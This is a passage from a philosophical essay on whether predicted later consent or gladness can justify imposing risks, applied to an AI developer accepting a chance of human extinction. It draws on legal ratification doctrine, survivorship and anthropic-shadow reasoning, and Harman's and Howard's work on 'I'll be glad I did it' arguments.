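The Don Juan case is the hardest for defenders of later consent. Don Juan has sex with women despite their refusal because he has good reason to believe they will feel differently afterwards. If later consent could make an act permissible, it seems he would be allowed to go ahead, but what he does is plainly rape.

Chwang first suggests that we are imagining women who later *welcome* what happened, which isn't the same as consenting to it. If a woman did not welcome it even afterwards, but did not mind it either, he thinks what Don Juan did was arguably permissible after all. Most people will find it easier to believe that the theory is wrong.

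Chwang's second reply is better. He grants that Don Juan acts wrongly, then imagines a woman who agreed yesterday but refuses now. If Don Juan goes ahead, he rapes her too, but nobody concludes from this that prior consent never counts. Chwang concludes that sex is a special case, in which a refusal usually outweighs consent given at another time. By contrast, if he promised to sell you his Beatles albums tomorrow for $50 and changed his mind overnight, he might be entitled to back out, but his change of mind would deserve less protection.

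The variation does show that the problem isn't unique to later consent. But besides sex, both versions involve the woman saying no at the time. Refusals have this force in other cases too. If the seller of the albums backed out, you might be able to demand compensation, but you could not normally walk into his house and take them.

In Sun's surgical example, a man with a broken nose agrees to an operation to restore its function and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. The surgeon, who is very good at predicting whether patients will like their results, does the cosmetic work anyway. The man loves his new nose and has no wish to press charges, but Sun thinks the surgeon still seriously wronged him. In another version, the man wakes up upset, though not enough to take action, and after a few years he no longer minds. On Chwang's account of consent, the surgeon would then have acted permissibly.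 Sun finds this implausible, and it does seem very odd for the surgeon's innocence to depend on how long the patient stays angry.

Sun also denies that earlier consent can override a refusal now, which is why Jessica's instructions that morning do not excuse her boyfriend. Tom Dougherty had discussed a patient who agrees to an operation without anaesthetic and then begs the surgeon to stop. He defended the surgeon's decision to carry on, on the grounds that pain and fear have distorted the patient's judgement. Sun thinks that the surgeon acts wrongly, and argues that the standard for valid consent should be high and the standard for valid refusal very low. Operating on someone without valid consent violates her, while holding back when she had in fact consented may disappoint her but does not wrong her in the same way, so it is safer to hold back when in doubt.

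Chwang argues that the objections apply to both prior and later consent or to neither. Critics can accept that and still reject both whenever the person is refusing now, as Sun does. Husak tentatively goes further. He discusses American programmes that let gamblers ban themselves from casinos, sometimes for life. In his example, Smith signed up years ago and now asks to be let in, while Jones has the same gambling problem but never signed. Husak thinks the manager should treat them alike, so that Smith's old consent makes no difference, although he admits that his intuitions are "frail and unstable". But perhaps Smith's signature gave the casino a standing to turn him away that it doesn't have with Jones.

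Prior consent is a much stronger justification when nobody is refusing at the time of the act, as when a patient signs a form and then goes under anaesthetic. Later consent is also most likely to justify an act in such cases. But the patient who signed could have prevented the operation by not signing, and a patient who is asked only afterwards can't.

Sun's argument covers high-stakes consent to what others do to our bodies, and Sun accepts that consent about property may work differently. The stakes with AI are high enough, but exposing people to a risk is not quite the same as touching them, so the argument applies to the developer only by analogy. Sun also does not think that overriding a refusal is always wrong, all things considered. A family may be right to commit a suicidal relative to hospital while she begs them not to, though they will be left with something like guilt. But the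 danger she is in justifies their decision, and would do so even if she never thanked them.

### Ratification in the law

Lawyers have long worked with a form of later consent. If someone makes a deal in your name without your authority, you can often adopt it afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the institute's influential statement of American law on people who act for others. To ratify is to affirm someone else's earlier act, which then has effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". A rule can therefore give later consent an effect on the past, and courts have had to work out in some detail when such a rule is fair.

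Ratification requires that the person who acted did so as an agent. The American Law Institute describes a case in which a business sent an unlawful advertisement by text message, and the recipient claimed that five other defendants had ratified it. The court held that they could not have, because the sender was not their agent. A developer that builds AI for its customers and investors isn't acting as the agent of the next generation either. It could claim to be, but agents owe loyalty to the people they represent. DeMott explains in *Ratification* that an agent who wants to deal for his own benefit needs quite specific consent from the person he represents.

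The principal, the person for whom the agent acts, must also have existed when the agent acted. An English court applied this rule in 1866 to the promoters of a hotel company, who had bought wine on its behalf before registering it. The company later ratified the purchase but went into liquidation before anyone had paid. The court held the promoters personally liable because the company could not ratify a contract made before it existed. Once registered, it could only have made a new contract on similar terms.

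By analogy, someone born in 2050 could not ratify what a developer did in 2026, though she could make her own agreement with the developer about what happens from then on. The four-year-old is better placed to ratify. According to DeMott, the chief drafter of the Restatement, American law requires only that the principal existed when the agent acted and has legal capacity when she ratifies, so a child can ratify once she grows up. English and Scots law require capacity at both times. DeMott thinks this extra requirement is unwarranted for individual people, since it could stop someone from accepting a good deal that an agent made for her when she was a minor.

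The principal must know what she is agreeing to. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by someone with full knowledge of all relevant events. DeMott describes an injured motorist whose lawyer settled his claim for $25,000 without authority and stole the money. The motorist recovered $25,000 from a fund that protects lawyers' clients, and the other driver's insurer argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court refused to decide that without more facts, partly because nothing he had signed stated that taking the money would ratify the settlement.

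Accepting a benefit sometimes counts as ratification. The Louisiana State Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984) recognises tacit ratification when a person accepts the benefit of an obligation, knowing that someone else incurred it on her behalf. But she must be able to refuse the benefit. LexPlug's *Wing v. Lederer* summarises an American case about work that someone ordered for Lederer without authority. He learned of the work only after it was done and could not undo it, so keeping the benefit did not commit him to anything. People who grow up with medicines that AI discovered, in cities that AI helped to design, are mostly in Lederer's position. Their use of the medicines is very little evidence that they consent to the risks taken with AI.

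Courts also limit how a principal can use hindsight. DeMott compares the power to ratify to a financial option, because the principal can wait to see how prices move and accept the deal only if it has become profitable. The Restatement protects the other party by making ratification ineffective once circumstances have changed so much that it would be unfair to them. In Germany the other party can demand an answer, and if none comes within two weeks, silence counts as a refusal. There is no such deadline when a parent or a developer relies on what people will think "one day".

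The principal also cannot usually ratify only the parts she likes. Most of the legal systems that DeMott compares do not allow this when it would disadvantage the other party, and someone who ratifies a deal also takes on responsibility for the lies the agent told to get it. A survivor who accepts the cures but rejects the 10% risk would not be ratifying the developer's decision. Some agreements cannot be ratified at all. In a case involving the company CompoSecure, the Delaware Supreme Court noted that nobody could ratify a sales agreement if it was void rather than merely voidable.

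All these rules count against the developer, but the last feature of ratification helps explain what Chwang got right. Under American law, a principal who ratifies normally gives up her claims against the agent, which is very close to what Chwang means by consent. French and Belgian law let her adopt the deal while expressly keeping her claims. Either way, DeMott is clear that the agent breached his duty by exceeding his authority, even if he made an honest mistake. The principal can give up her claims afterwards, but this doesn't mean that he was free to act as he did. Most examples of later consent make more sense on this view. Chwang's graduate student, for instance, should have asked before citing the draft, and Chwang was entitled to waive any complaint when the student asked late.

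### The developer's best case

Suppose that later consent can sometimes make an act permissible from the start. Suppose also that the developer is held to the most lenient standard, under which people don't have to express consent as long as they are disposed not to mind once they know the facts. In the running example, the 95% would then be the share of later people with that disposition, and we can set aside the worry that the developer brainwashed them. Even after all the objections, this theory is still most plausible for an act that is for the person's own good, that nobody subject to it is refusing, and that the agent could not have asked about beforehand.

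Carter's theory was about paternalism, so it requires that the act be done for the good of the person who later consents. The developer's motives are mixed, as a mother's may be, but it would presumably build the same system if the four-year-old did not exist. Even if the developer's main aim were to benefit the child, the possible extinction of everyone else is the kind of disaster for others that Van De Veer mentions as a reason why consent might not be enough.

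Many adults, including Häggström, object now, and the theory is weakest when people refuse in the present. Unlike Mill's officer, a developer that can either go ahead now or wait also has time to ask people, though asking may be expensive and the developer may dislike the answer. If people would die during the wait from diseases that the AI could have cured, that is a reason to go ahead, but it would be just as strong a reason if nobody was ever going to consent.

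People not yet born aren't refusing, and nobody can ask them. But the legal comparison fails completely for them, because they did not exist when the developer acted. When they grow up, they can decide not to hold the decision against the developer, but that would not mean they had authorised it.

The developer's case is strongest for young children. The four-year-old has no view about advanced AI, and under Davis's third preference the woman she will become has a real claim to speak for her. But parents normally make decisions for their children, such as whether a child has an operation or changes school. If the girl's parents oppose the risk, the developer is replacing their judgement with its own guess about what she will think in twenty years.

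Suppose all the parents in a town agree, and the town has 1,000 four-year-olds. If the AI turns out well and the 95% figure is accurate, about 950 of them will grow up not minding what the developer did, and about 50 will mind. A doctor with a single unconscious patient might reasonably act on a 95% chance of consent, because she probably won't be treating anyone against his will. The developer is almost certain to be exposing some children to risk who will never consent, and it knows this, though it can't tell which ones. Each of the 950 can give up her own complaint, but not the complaints of the other 50.

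## Counting the outcomes that leave no one to answer

If the AI turns out well, the forecast is that about 950 of the town's 1,000 four-year-olds will grow up not minding, and about 50 will mind. But the running example also includes a 10% chance that the AI kills all of them. In that case none of them would mind, compared with about 50 in the good outcome.

### Two figures for one prediction

Take one of these children, and ignore every cause of death except the AI. With probability 1 − *p* she grows up, and if she grows up, she approves with probability *a*. So the probability that she lives and approves is (1 − *p*)*a*. To get the rate of approval among people who live to answer, we divide by the probability of living to answer:

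(1 − *p*)*a* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *a*

The risk cancels out. With *a* at 95%, the figures are:

| Risk of extinction (*p*) | Approval among those who live to answer | Chance that she lives and approves | Chance that she lives and disapproves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 94.05% | 4.95% |
| 10% | 95% | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| 50% | 95% | 47.5% | 2.5% |

This is the *survivorship asymmetry*, in which people can approve after a good outcome but no one is left to object after extinction. If you ask only survivors, the approval rate is 95% whether the developer took a 1% risk or a 50% risk, so you cannot infer the size of the risk from their answers. The last column shows that the chance of the developer ever facing a complaint from this child falls as the risk rises, because she is dead in some of the futures in which she would have complained.

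Even if 95% of the people who live through this will approve, the chance that this child will grow up to approve is below 95% unless the risk is zero. In the running example, it is 85.5%.

That figure falls as the risk rises, but only slightly. If *p* rises from 10% to 11%, the figure falls by 0.95 percentage points. If *p* stays at 10% and *a* falls from 95% to 94%, the figure falls by 0.9 points. An extra one-in-a-hundred chance of killing everyone therefore counts about as much as displeasing one more survivor in every hundred.

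The developer will also leave either all 1,000 children alive or none, so nobody who gives an opinion will have seen the harm. If a doctor instead gave 1,000 patients a treatment with a separate 10% risk of death for each, about 100 would die, and the other 900 or so would know about the deaths and could take them into account when asked whether the doctor had done right.

All this assumes that *a* is fixed. If *a* is the share of *informed* survivors who endorse the decision, it should fall as *p* rises, since fewer people will endorse a 50% risk of extinction than a 1% risk. Survivors' answers would then depend on the risk, but only because someone had told them what it was. A judge who has that estimate can use it directly, without guessing how survivors would respond to it.

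### What if lightning strikes?

Philosophers of paternalism have debated a milder version of this problem. In a passage of his 1986 book that Chwang quotes, Van De Veer points out that a person you restrain for his own good may be killed, by lightning or a car for example, before he can consent. If your permission depended on his consent, then whether you acted rightly would depend on whether such an accident happened later. Van De Veer calls this "a curious element in any proposed justification". Chwang uses the term *bilking* for cases where something, such as death, prevents the consent you expected.

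Chwang replies by distinguishing *factual* judgements of an act, which depend on how things actually turn out, from *evidential* ones, which depend on what the agent could reasonably expect. Suppose you save a drowning child who grows up to be the next Hitler. A utilitarian who judges by the facts will say you acted wrongly, though perhaps not that you deserve blame. One who judges by the evidence will say you acted rightly.

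If we judge by the evidence, lightning doesn't undermine the justification, because the person who intervened had good reason to expect consent and a later accident doesn't change that. If we judge by the facts, lightning can undermine a justification from later consent, but bad luck can also undermine one from prior consent, as it does for the surgeon whom meddlers deceive. Either way, Chwang says, the two kinds of consent are equally vulnerable. Critics reach a different result only by judging later consent by the facts and prior consent by the evidence. He thinks we don't need to decide which way of judging is correct, and that Husak took on an avoidable commitment when he answered the bilking objection in 1981 by relying on reasonable expectations.

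This reasoning works for unrelated accidents, such as a lightning strike. If an officer drags a man off an unsafe bridge and a car kills the man the next morning, nobody would conclude that the officer should have left him alone.

### Deaths that the act itself causes

A developer could try to use the same reply, arguing that it reasonably expects people to consent, and that if extinction prevents them from doing so, this is bad luck of the kind Chwang has already addressed.

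To test this, imagine two patients who arrive at a hospital unconscious after road accidents. Each also has a painful knee, unrelated to the accident, which a surgeon decides to repair without waiting for him to wake. The first patient's other injuries have a 10% chance of killing him before he wakes, whether or not the surgeon operates on his knee. The second patient's other injuries are trivial, but the knee operation has a 10% chance of killing him. Either man, if he wakes, has a 95% chance of being happy with his knee and having no complaint.

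Both surgeons can expect consent with a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 = 85.5%. If a reasonable expectation of consent is all that matters, they are equally justified. But only the second surgeon has risked a man's life for the sake of his knee. Chwang concedes that later consent may in practice be much less certain than prior consent, so that expectations of it often fall below whatever threshold we require. But a threshold of 90% would stop both surgeons, and for the same reason.

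When the first patient dies of his injuries, we can still say that he would probably have consented if he had lived, because imagining that he lived doesn't change the operation. The operation itself killed the second patient, so to imagine that he lived and consented, we have to imagine an operation that went well. His probable consent to that operation doesn't address the complaint that the real one killed him.

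Prior consent doesn't seem to have this weakness. A patient who signs up for a bypass operation with an 8% risk of death has still agreed to that risk if he dies. In Chwang's parallel case, outsiders ruin the surgeon's justification, rather than the operation itself, and they play the same role as the lightning. An act can prevent the consent meant to justify it only if that consent comes afterwards. This looks like an exception to Chwang's claim that either both kinds of consent can justify an act or neither can.

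Carter's version of the theory, as Van De Veer reports it, handles the lightning case more easily, because it requires only that a person be disposed to consent once asked or informed. If an officer seizes a man on Monday and lightning kills the man on Friday, he has had four days in which to be disposed to consent, even if nobody asked him. A developer might say the same about people who live for a year after the release of an AI that then kills them. They would have had the time, though the four-year-old would still have been only five. But the most relevant fact anyone could have told them during that year is that the AI was going to kill them, and it is hard to believe that many would have consented on hearing it.

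### Three rules for silence

Anyone who wants to add up approval over all the possible outcomes has to decide what to do about the silent ones. They can ignore them, count them as cases in which nobody has given consent, or count them as objections. In the running example the three rules produce these totals:

| How to treat extinction | Approve | Object | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 95% | 5% | – |
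| Count it as consent not given | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10% |
| Count it as an objection | 85.5% | 14.5% | – |

People who say "you'll thank me" usually ignore those who won't be able to answer, and often this does no harm. A school that surveys its former pupils can leave out those killed by lightning, since there is no reason to think they liked their teachers any less than the others did. But leaving people out is a mistake when the act being judged is the reason they can't answer.

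Counting silence as missing consent at least makes the risk visible. But suppose researchers follow up 1,000 adults who took an experimental drug as children. They find 855 who approve and 45 who don't, and they cannot trace the other 100, who have moved abroad. In a second study the numbers are the same, except that the drug killed the 100. On this rule the two studies have identical results: 85.5% consented, 4.5% objected, and 10% gave no answer. The rule treats a person killed by the drug exactly like a person who changed her address. (Doctors who enrol emergency patients in research and ask them later meet the same difficulty when a patient dies first.)

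Gunderson would object to the rule for another reason. Writing about genetic changes that pass to later generations, he argues that it is incoherent to say that people not yet born are now failing to consent, so their "failure" cannot count against anything we do. He also takes up the bioethicist Søren Holm's remark that the lack of consent would be just as much of a problem when the act benefits future people. It would be absurd to let a child be born with Tay-Sachs, a devastating genetic disease, on the grounds that she never agreed to our preventing it.

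Gunderson's argument does show that missing consent is not automatically a reason against an act. It has less force against counting the people whom extinction would kill as not having consented, since billions of them, including the four-year-old, exist when the developer decides. It has more force against counting people who would have been born in 2050 and now never will be, because there is nobody whose consent is missing. So the count should include only people who are alive when the developer acts, and the loss of later generations should be argued for in some other way.

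If silence counts as an objection, the second drug study has 145 objectors, while the first still has 45. The effect of counting silence this way also grows with the risk. At *p* = 50%, objections outnumber approvals by 52.5% to 47.5%. If silence counts as missing consent instead, approvals stay at 47.5% but objections fall to 2.5%.

The obvious worry is that we would be attributing views to the dead that they never expressed. How serious this is depends on which attitude we are counting. If we are counting gladness about the outcome, fairness requires us to set the survivors' feelings about their outcome against the feelings the dead would have about theirs, which are not hard to guess. It is harder to guess whether the dead would endorse the decision. The bypass patient who accepted an 8% risk and died may have no complaint against anyone. A reasonable person who judges a gamble by its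 odds should reach the same verdict whether she wins or loses, so if 30% of informed survivors would endorse the developer's decision, perhaps about 30% of the dead would have too.

In that case, the fact that the dead cannot answer would not distort the result. But there would also be no reason to care about the survivors' verdict in particular, because people alive today could judge the same odds before anyone had died or benefited from the developer's luck.

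Even counting silence as objection is lenient if the test is only whether more people approve than object. That test counts a death and a mild grievance as one objection each. The developer in the running example passes by 85.5 to 14.5, and with *a* at 95% would keep passing until the risk of extinction reached about 47%.

### Thirty-five gambles

A developer rarely takes only one risk. Aaronson calls his 2% limit his *Faust parameter* and defends it by arguing that many other things threaten humanity and that AI may save us from some of them. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. After a few dozen such releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive.

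The arithmetic is simple if we assume that the gambles are independent and equally risky. The chance of surviving *n* gambles at 2% each is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times:

| Gambles at 2% each | Chance that humanity survives them all | Record that survivors can look back on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 10 successes, no failures |
| 34 | 50.3% | 34 successes, no failures |
| 35 | 49.3% | 35 successes, no failures |
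| 100 | 13% | 100 successes, no failures |

If each release carries a 2% risk of killing everyone, the chance of survival falls below one half at the thirty-fifth release, but anyone still alive will have seen only successes. Keeping the total risk over 35 releases to 2% would mean accepting only about 0.06% for each.

Predictions of approval would look just as accurate as predictions of safety. Before each release, the developer forecasts that 95% of people will approve, and if anyone survives, a survey can confirm the forecast. By the thirty-sixth release, the developer could point to 35 correct forecasts of gratitude. A more reckless developer, whose releases each had a 10% chance of killing everyone, could present the same record if people survived all 35, which has a probability of about 2.5%.

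### Is survival evidence of low risk?

The survivors of 35 gambles might answer that their record is a reason to doubt the risk was ever as high as 2%. Researchers who study natural catastrophes disagree about whether this kind of reasoning works.

The dispute arose partly from fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, might start a process that destroyed the Earth, or even the observable universe. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had offered some reassurance about such experiments in 1983. Cosmic rays cause far more violent collisions than any collider could in the near future, and the Earth and the Moon have survived them for about 4.5 billion years. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom argue that long survival alone does not establish safety, because observers can only ever find that their own species has survived so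 far.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates the point with a small model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a supervolcano erupts during some period, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 planets like ours, 50 have no eruption. The other 50 have one, and people survive on only five of them. So 55 planets still have inhabitants, and only five of those have an eruption in their past. The inhabitants would see a rate of one in eleven when the true chance was one in two, which is 5.5 times as high. If nobody can survive an eruption, no inhabited planet has one in its past, however common eruptions are. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone, and that the cosmic-ray argument should not comfort us. They call the range of past catastrophes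 that we could not have lived to observe the *anthropic shadow*.

Their main critic, Thomas (2024), claims in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it doesn't matter in itself that we could not easily have had different evidence.

He imagines Jack, who lives on Earth after many generations and finds that eruptions have been rare and never fatal. Jill studies the Earth's history from Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Unlike Jack, she could have discovered that everyone on Earth was dead. But they have learned the same things about the Earth, and differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. If Jill can justifiably conclude from the record that eruptions are rare, it is hard to see why Jack can't.

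People who believe in the shadow often compare our situation to fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. The net catches only large fish, so you can't learn anything about small fish from the catch. Thomas replies that this depends on where the net came from. If someone designed it to catch every fish in this pond, the size of its holes is good evidence that the pond has no small fish. He makes a similar point about diets. If you seek out 100-year-olds who eat Mediterranean food, you learn very little about the food from the fact that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. But if you had picked ten young people on that diet at random and all of them had reached 100, you would have learned a good deal.

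Thomas accepts the arithmetic behind the factor of 5.5 but thinks it omits half of the evidence. Given that we have survived, the record does tend to show fewer eruptions than we would expect from the true rate. But our long survival is also evidence that the true rate is low. He shows that the two effects cancel out, so the observed rate is a fair guide to the true one.

Thomas makes the same criticism of a 2019 estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. They found that humanity's survival for roughly 200,000 years is a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is one in 100 million than if it is seven in 100,000. But they worried that finding a long safe period in our past might be uninformative, because any species would need one before it could investigate its own past. Thomas replies that the safe period is still something we have discovered about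 the world, and that it counts in full as evidence.

Thomas's argument rests on the assumption that we should keep matching our confidence to the known chances, as we do with coins, and he acknowledges that others will dispute this. Some philosophers think that when the number of people who will ever live depends on chance, merely learning which of them you are can change the odds you should assign. Thomas seems to be right on the main point, mostly because it would be odd if Jill and Jack could share all their evidence about volcanoes and only Jill could learn from it.

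So survivors may treat survival as evidence, and it can be strong evidence against enormous risks, but it is poor evidence against modest risks that accumulate. If they begin by thinking it equally likely that each gamble carries a 50% risk or a 2% risk, the chance of surviving five gambles is about 3% in the first case and 90% in the second. After five successes, the probability that the risk is 50% has dropped from one half to about 3%. If they instead begin by thinking 2% and 0.1% equally likely, the chance of surviving 35 gambles is 49% in the first case and 97% in the second. After 35 successes, there is still about a one in three chance that the risk is 2%.

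Thomas's argument also doesn't support the developer's appeal to approval. Survival is evidence about the danger because it is less likely when the danger is greater. But the rate of approval among survivors is *a* at every level of danger, so once people know they have survived, they learn nothing more about the danger from finding out that 95% of them approve.

Reasoning from volcanoes to AI is also difficult because a volcano stays much the same between eruptions, while AI systems change between releases. Ćirković and colleagues note that it is generally hard to learn about hazards of human origin from the statistics of the distant past. The recent past may not be much more informative. Häggström wrote in August 2025 that no model released so far had caused a society-scale disaster, but he attributed this mostly to the models not yet being capable enough to seriously test the companies'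 safety evaluations. If each system is more capable than the last, surviving the first 35 is mainly evidence about those 35 rather than about later systems.

### Where the asymmetry weakens

The asymmetry is complete only for extinction. Suppose the bad 10% in the running example were instead a collapse of civilisation that the four-year-old survived, and that nobody who lived through it approved. Approval among those who live to answer would then be 85.5% instead of 95%. This makes the survivors-only figure look even worse as a test, since a developer would score higher by risking everyone's death than by risking their misery. Many people would also die in a real collapse, and leaving them out of the count would raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

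People who can't object afterwards may have objected beforehand. If an adult refuses the risk today and AI later kills him, we don't have to imagine his objection. Aaronson, however, has said that he would accept a 1% risk, so if a developer took that risk and everyone died, it would be a mistake to count Aaronson's death as an objection. Some objections also apply to the good outcome. Häggström expects advanced AI to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society even if nothing goes catastrophically wrong, and he thinks that imposing this without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice to everyone. What adults say now can therefore replace much of the guesswork about what they would say later, but we still have to guess for small children and people not yet born.

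Waiting also leaves some people unable to answer. If the developer holds back for ten years, and the AI would have produced a cure for some disease in the second year, then the people who die of that disease in the remaining eight cannot complain about the delay. Those alive at the end of the ten years may be very glad that the developer waited, but asking only them would leave out these deaths, just as asking only survivors leaves out extinction. Whatever rule we choose for people who cannot answer, we have to apply it both to those who die because of a delay and to those lost in an extinction. People dispute how many would die because of a delay, and the number depends on what the AI could really have done for them.

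These deaths are less hidden than extinction would be, because the patients leave relatives and doctors who can describe the harm the delay caused. Many patients can also speak for themselves while they are ill. An adult with incurable cancer may say that she would rather take the 10% risk than wait, but a four-year-old, whether healthy or ill with leukaemia, cannot tell us which she would prefer.

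## Comparing the approval each option would receive

The 95% in the running example covers people who live after the developer goes ahead and the AI turns out well. But if the developer waits, the people who live after that decision will have opinions about it too. Perhaps 95% of them would approve of waiting, or perhaps only 40%. Without some idea of that figure, the developer can't use the 95% for going ahead to choose between the two options.

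### Being glad either way

Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she had to choose between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, so she concluded that she should. This seems a sensible way to decide.

She then applies the same reasoning to harder choices. Suppose your baby son, Stevie, is deaf, and a cochlear implant would let him hear and learn to speak. You have deaf friends whose deafness has shaped their characters, and who don't wish they had been cured as babies. You predict that if you decide against the implant, you will love the deaf man Stevie becomes and be glad of your decision, as he probably will be too. So you decide against it. Or suppose a fourteen-year-old girl is thinking of having a baby. She knows that she would love the child and would never wish him away, so she concludes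 that she should conceive now.

Most people think the girl is making a mistake. Stevie's case is more controversial. Harman believes Stevie's parents should choose the implant because deafness closes off important possibilities. Howard doubts that a deaf life is worse, and thinks the parents may be right to refuse the implant, though not for this reason.

The reasoning must go wrong somewhere, because it can support both sides of the same choice. If the girl waits until her twenties and has a son, Tommy, she will love him and be glad she waited. The reasoning therefore implies both that she should conceive now and that she should wait.

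Harman also rejects the argument that either choice is acceptable because the girl will be glad whichever she makes. Her life would go so much better if she waited that it would be unreasonable to have a baby at fourteen, and an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this. Similarly, if the developer learned that later people would approve of whichever option it chose, it couldn't conclude that both options were acceptable.

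### Why later preferences don't carry back

Harman proposes a principle that would make this kind of reasoning work, which she calls *Reflection for Desires*. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it in the future, and that she won't be in a worse position then to judge the facts or what is valuable.

Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs, that you should treat your later self as an expert. If you know that by this evening you will have better evidence and will reasonably be 80% confident that it will rain at the weekend, it would be odd to be only 30% confident now. Harman thinks this may be right for beliefs because they always aim at the truth, and the truth about the weekend doesn't change between now and this evening. But she argues that what it is reasonable to prefer does change,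 because the people we love change.

At thirty, with a fifteen-year-old son, the girl may admit that her life would have been easier if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much. She still doesn't wish she had waited, because then her son wouldn't exist. Her preference seems reasonable because she loves him. But at fourteen she has no son to love, so she doesn't have that reason to conceive. Stevie already exists when his parents decide, but they can't yet love the particular man he will become, with the character and friendships that deafness has helped to form.

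A defender of Reflection for Desires could say that love has warped these parents' judgement, and that they ought to prefer whatever would have been better. Harman replies that people can reasonably prefer the way things went even when they know the alternative was better. This seems right, since few of us would tell a mother to wish her son out of existence because she could have had an easier life with another child.

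Reasonable preferences can change with the passage of time as well as with love. Harman discusses a choice between a very painful operation on Saturday and a less painful one on Sunday. On Thursday you would choose Sunday's operation. But if you woke up on Sunday unable to remember whether you had already had the operation, you would hope you had had the more painful one on Saturday, because then it would be over. People who live after the AI turns out well are in a similar position. They would much rather have already faced a 10% risk than still have to face a 1% risk, and they also know they survived. Neither fact gives anyone a reason in advance to choose a 10% risk over a 1% risk.

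A fifty-year-old woman in 2080 may have two children with a husband she met through work that AI created. If the developer had waited, she might have had a different career and family, or never have been born. Her gladness that the developer didn't wait is as reasonable as the young mother's, but nobody has those attachments yet when the developer decides.

### Facts that cancel the evidence

Harman doesn't think that "I'll be glad I did it" is always bad reasoning. On the evening of the film, working would improve her paper, and this explains both why she would be glad and why she should work. Her predicted gladness was therefore a good sign that she should stay at home. She calls it a *defeasible* reason, meaning one that further facts can cancel. Howard takes from her a partial list of such facts, or *defeaters*:

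- The later gladness would be unreasonable, as when a drug makes you pleased with terrible choices.
- It would result from misleading evidence. For example, an explorer might wrongly believe that she had made a great discovery.
- It would come from love for someone, as with the young mother.
- It would come from being unable to identify with the person you would otherwise have been, as with an adult who can't imagine himself without his deafness.

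Love and identity apply to almost everyone who grows up after a technological revolution. Harman says that someone who doesn't know of a defeater may be unlucky rather than a bad reasoner, but a developer can hardly claim ignorance here, since anyone can predict that people in 2080 will love their families.

Later people may be glad of either choice, and Harman also has a counterexample to the idea that we should pick the one that would make them *more* glad. Mary has four children and is only just coping. She knows that a fifth would make life considerably worse for her and the other four. If she has the baby, she will adore it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. If she doesn't, she will be mildly pleased with her good sense. As Harman puts it, "Prudence does not stir the same passion or intensity that love does". Mary shouldn't have the fifth child, even though she would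 be more glad of that choice.

The developer would face the same imbalance. A man whom the AI cured of a fatal disease may feel intensely grateful for the rest of his life, but someone who is alive because nobody took a 10% risk of killing him in 2026 will probably go years without thinking about it.

### Howard's test

Howard begins with a principle she calls *Future Endorsement*. Under this principle, I may treat you in a way you can't endorse now if I can predict that you will reasonably endorse it in the future.

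She sees much in its favour. It fits what parents do when they give their children piano lessons or unfamiliar food. It requires parents to think about what the child herself will value, which is useful when people disagree about what is good for her. It also doesn't require them to do what is best for the child. For instance, medical experts suggest that a child with an implant needs a home where people speak, but a deaf single mother may have good reasons to raise her son in sign language instead. She may be able to justify that choice to him without showing that it was the best one available.

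Howard nevertheless rejects Future Endorsement because a parent who relies on it considers the attitudes of only one of the adults the child could become. Those attitudes may depend on the parent's choice, and the parent has no reason to give them more weight than the attitudes the child would have as an adult if the parent chose differently.

In place of Future Endorsement, Howard proposes a test that she calls *Predictive Glad/Conjectured Regret*. I am justified in acting on your behalf if I can reasonably predict that you will reasonably be glad I acted, and can also reasonably suppose that you would reasonably have regretted it if I hadn't. By "regret" she means preferring that things had gone differently. The possible results look like this:

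| After the act | After holding back | Example | What the comparison justifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glad | Sorry | Harman's evening of work | Acting |
| Glad | Glad | Stevie's implant | Neither option |
| Sorry | Sorry | Milo and school | Neither option |
| Sorry | Glad | A surprise party for someone who hates them | Holding back |

Milo, the bored boy in the children's book *The Phantom Tollbooth*, longs to be out of school when he is there and in school when he isn't. His parents may have excellent reasons to send him to school, but his later attitudes aren't among them.

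Howard doesn't ask how strongly the person would feel, because the choice itself would shape the values behind the feeling. She also stresses that two approvals don't make both options acceptable. They only mean that the parent has to decide on other grounds. (In one of her examples, about a father who breaks his son's legs to make him a better clown, she also considers whether the son's approval is trustworthy in the first place.)

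Harman noticed a possible weakness in the test. If love can make it reasonable to be glad of a wrong decision, perhaps some experiences can make it reasonable to regret a right one. Howard says Harman rejected a very similar test for this reason, but Harman leaves the matter open. She considers torture as a possible example and can't find a convincing case. A delay in developing AI might come close to being one. A mother whose son dies during the delay, of a disease the AI would have cured, may reasonably wish for the rest of her life that the developer had gone ahead, even if it was right to wait. This isn't quite the case Harman has in mind, since the delay really was worse for someone the mother loves. But it suggests that regret can be reasonable without showing that a decision was wrong.

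### Is gladness evidence at all?

Harman and Howard disagree about whether predicted gladness is a reason to act. Harman thinks it is a good reason, though other considerations can defeat it. Howard thinks that by itself it is no reason, not even a defeasible one. In her view, Harman's example of working for an evening instead of seeing a film seems convincing only because we assume that Harman would have regretted the film. If the alternative had been to catch up with an old friend, Harman would have been glad either way, although neither choice would have changed whom she loved or who she was. Howard therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who says "you'll be glad I did it".

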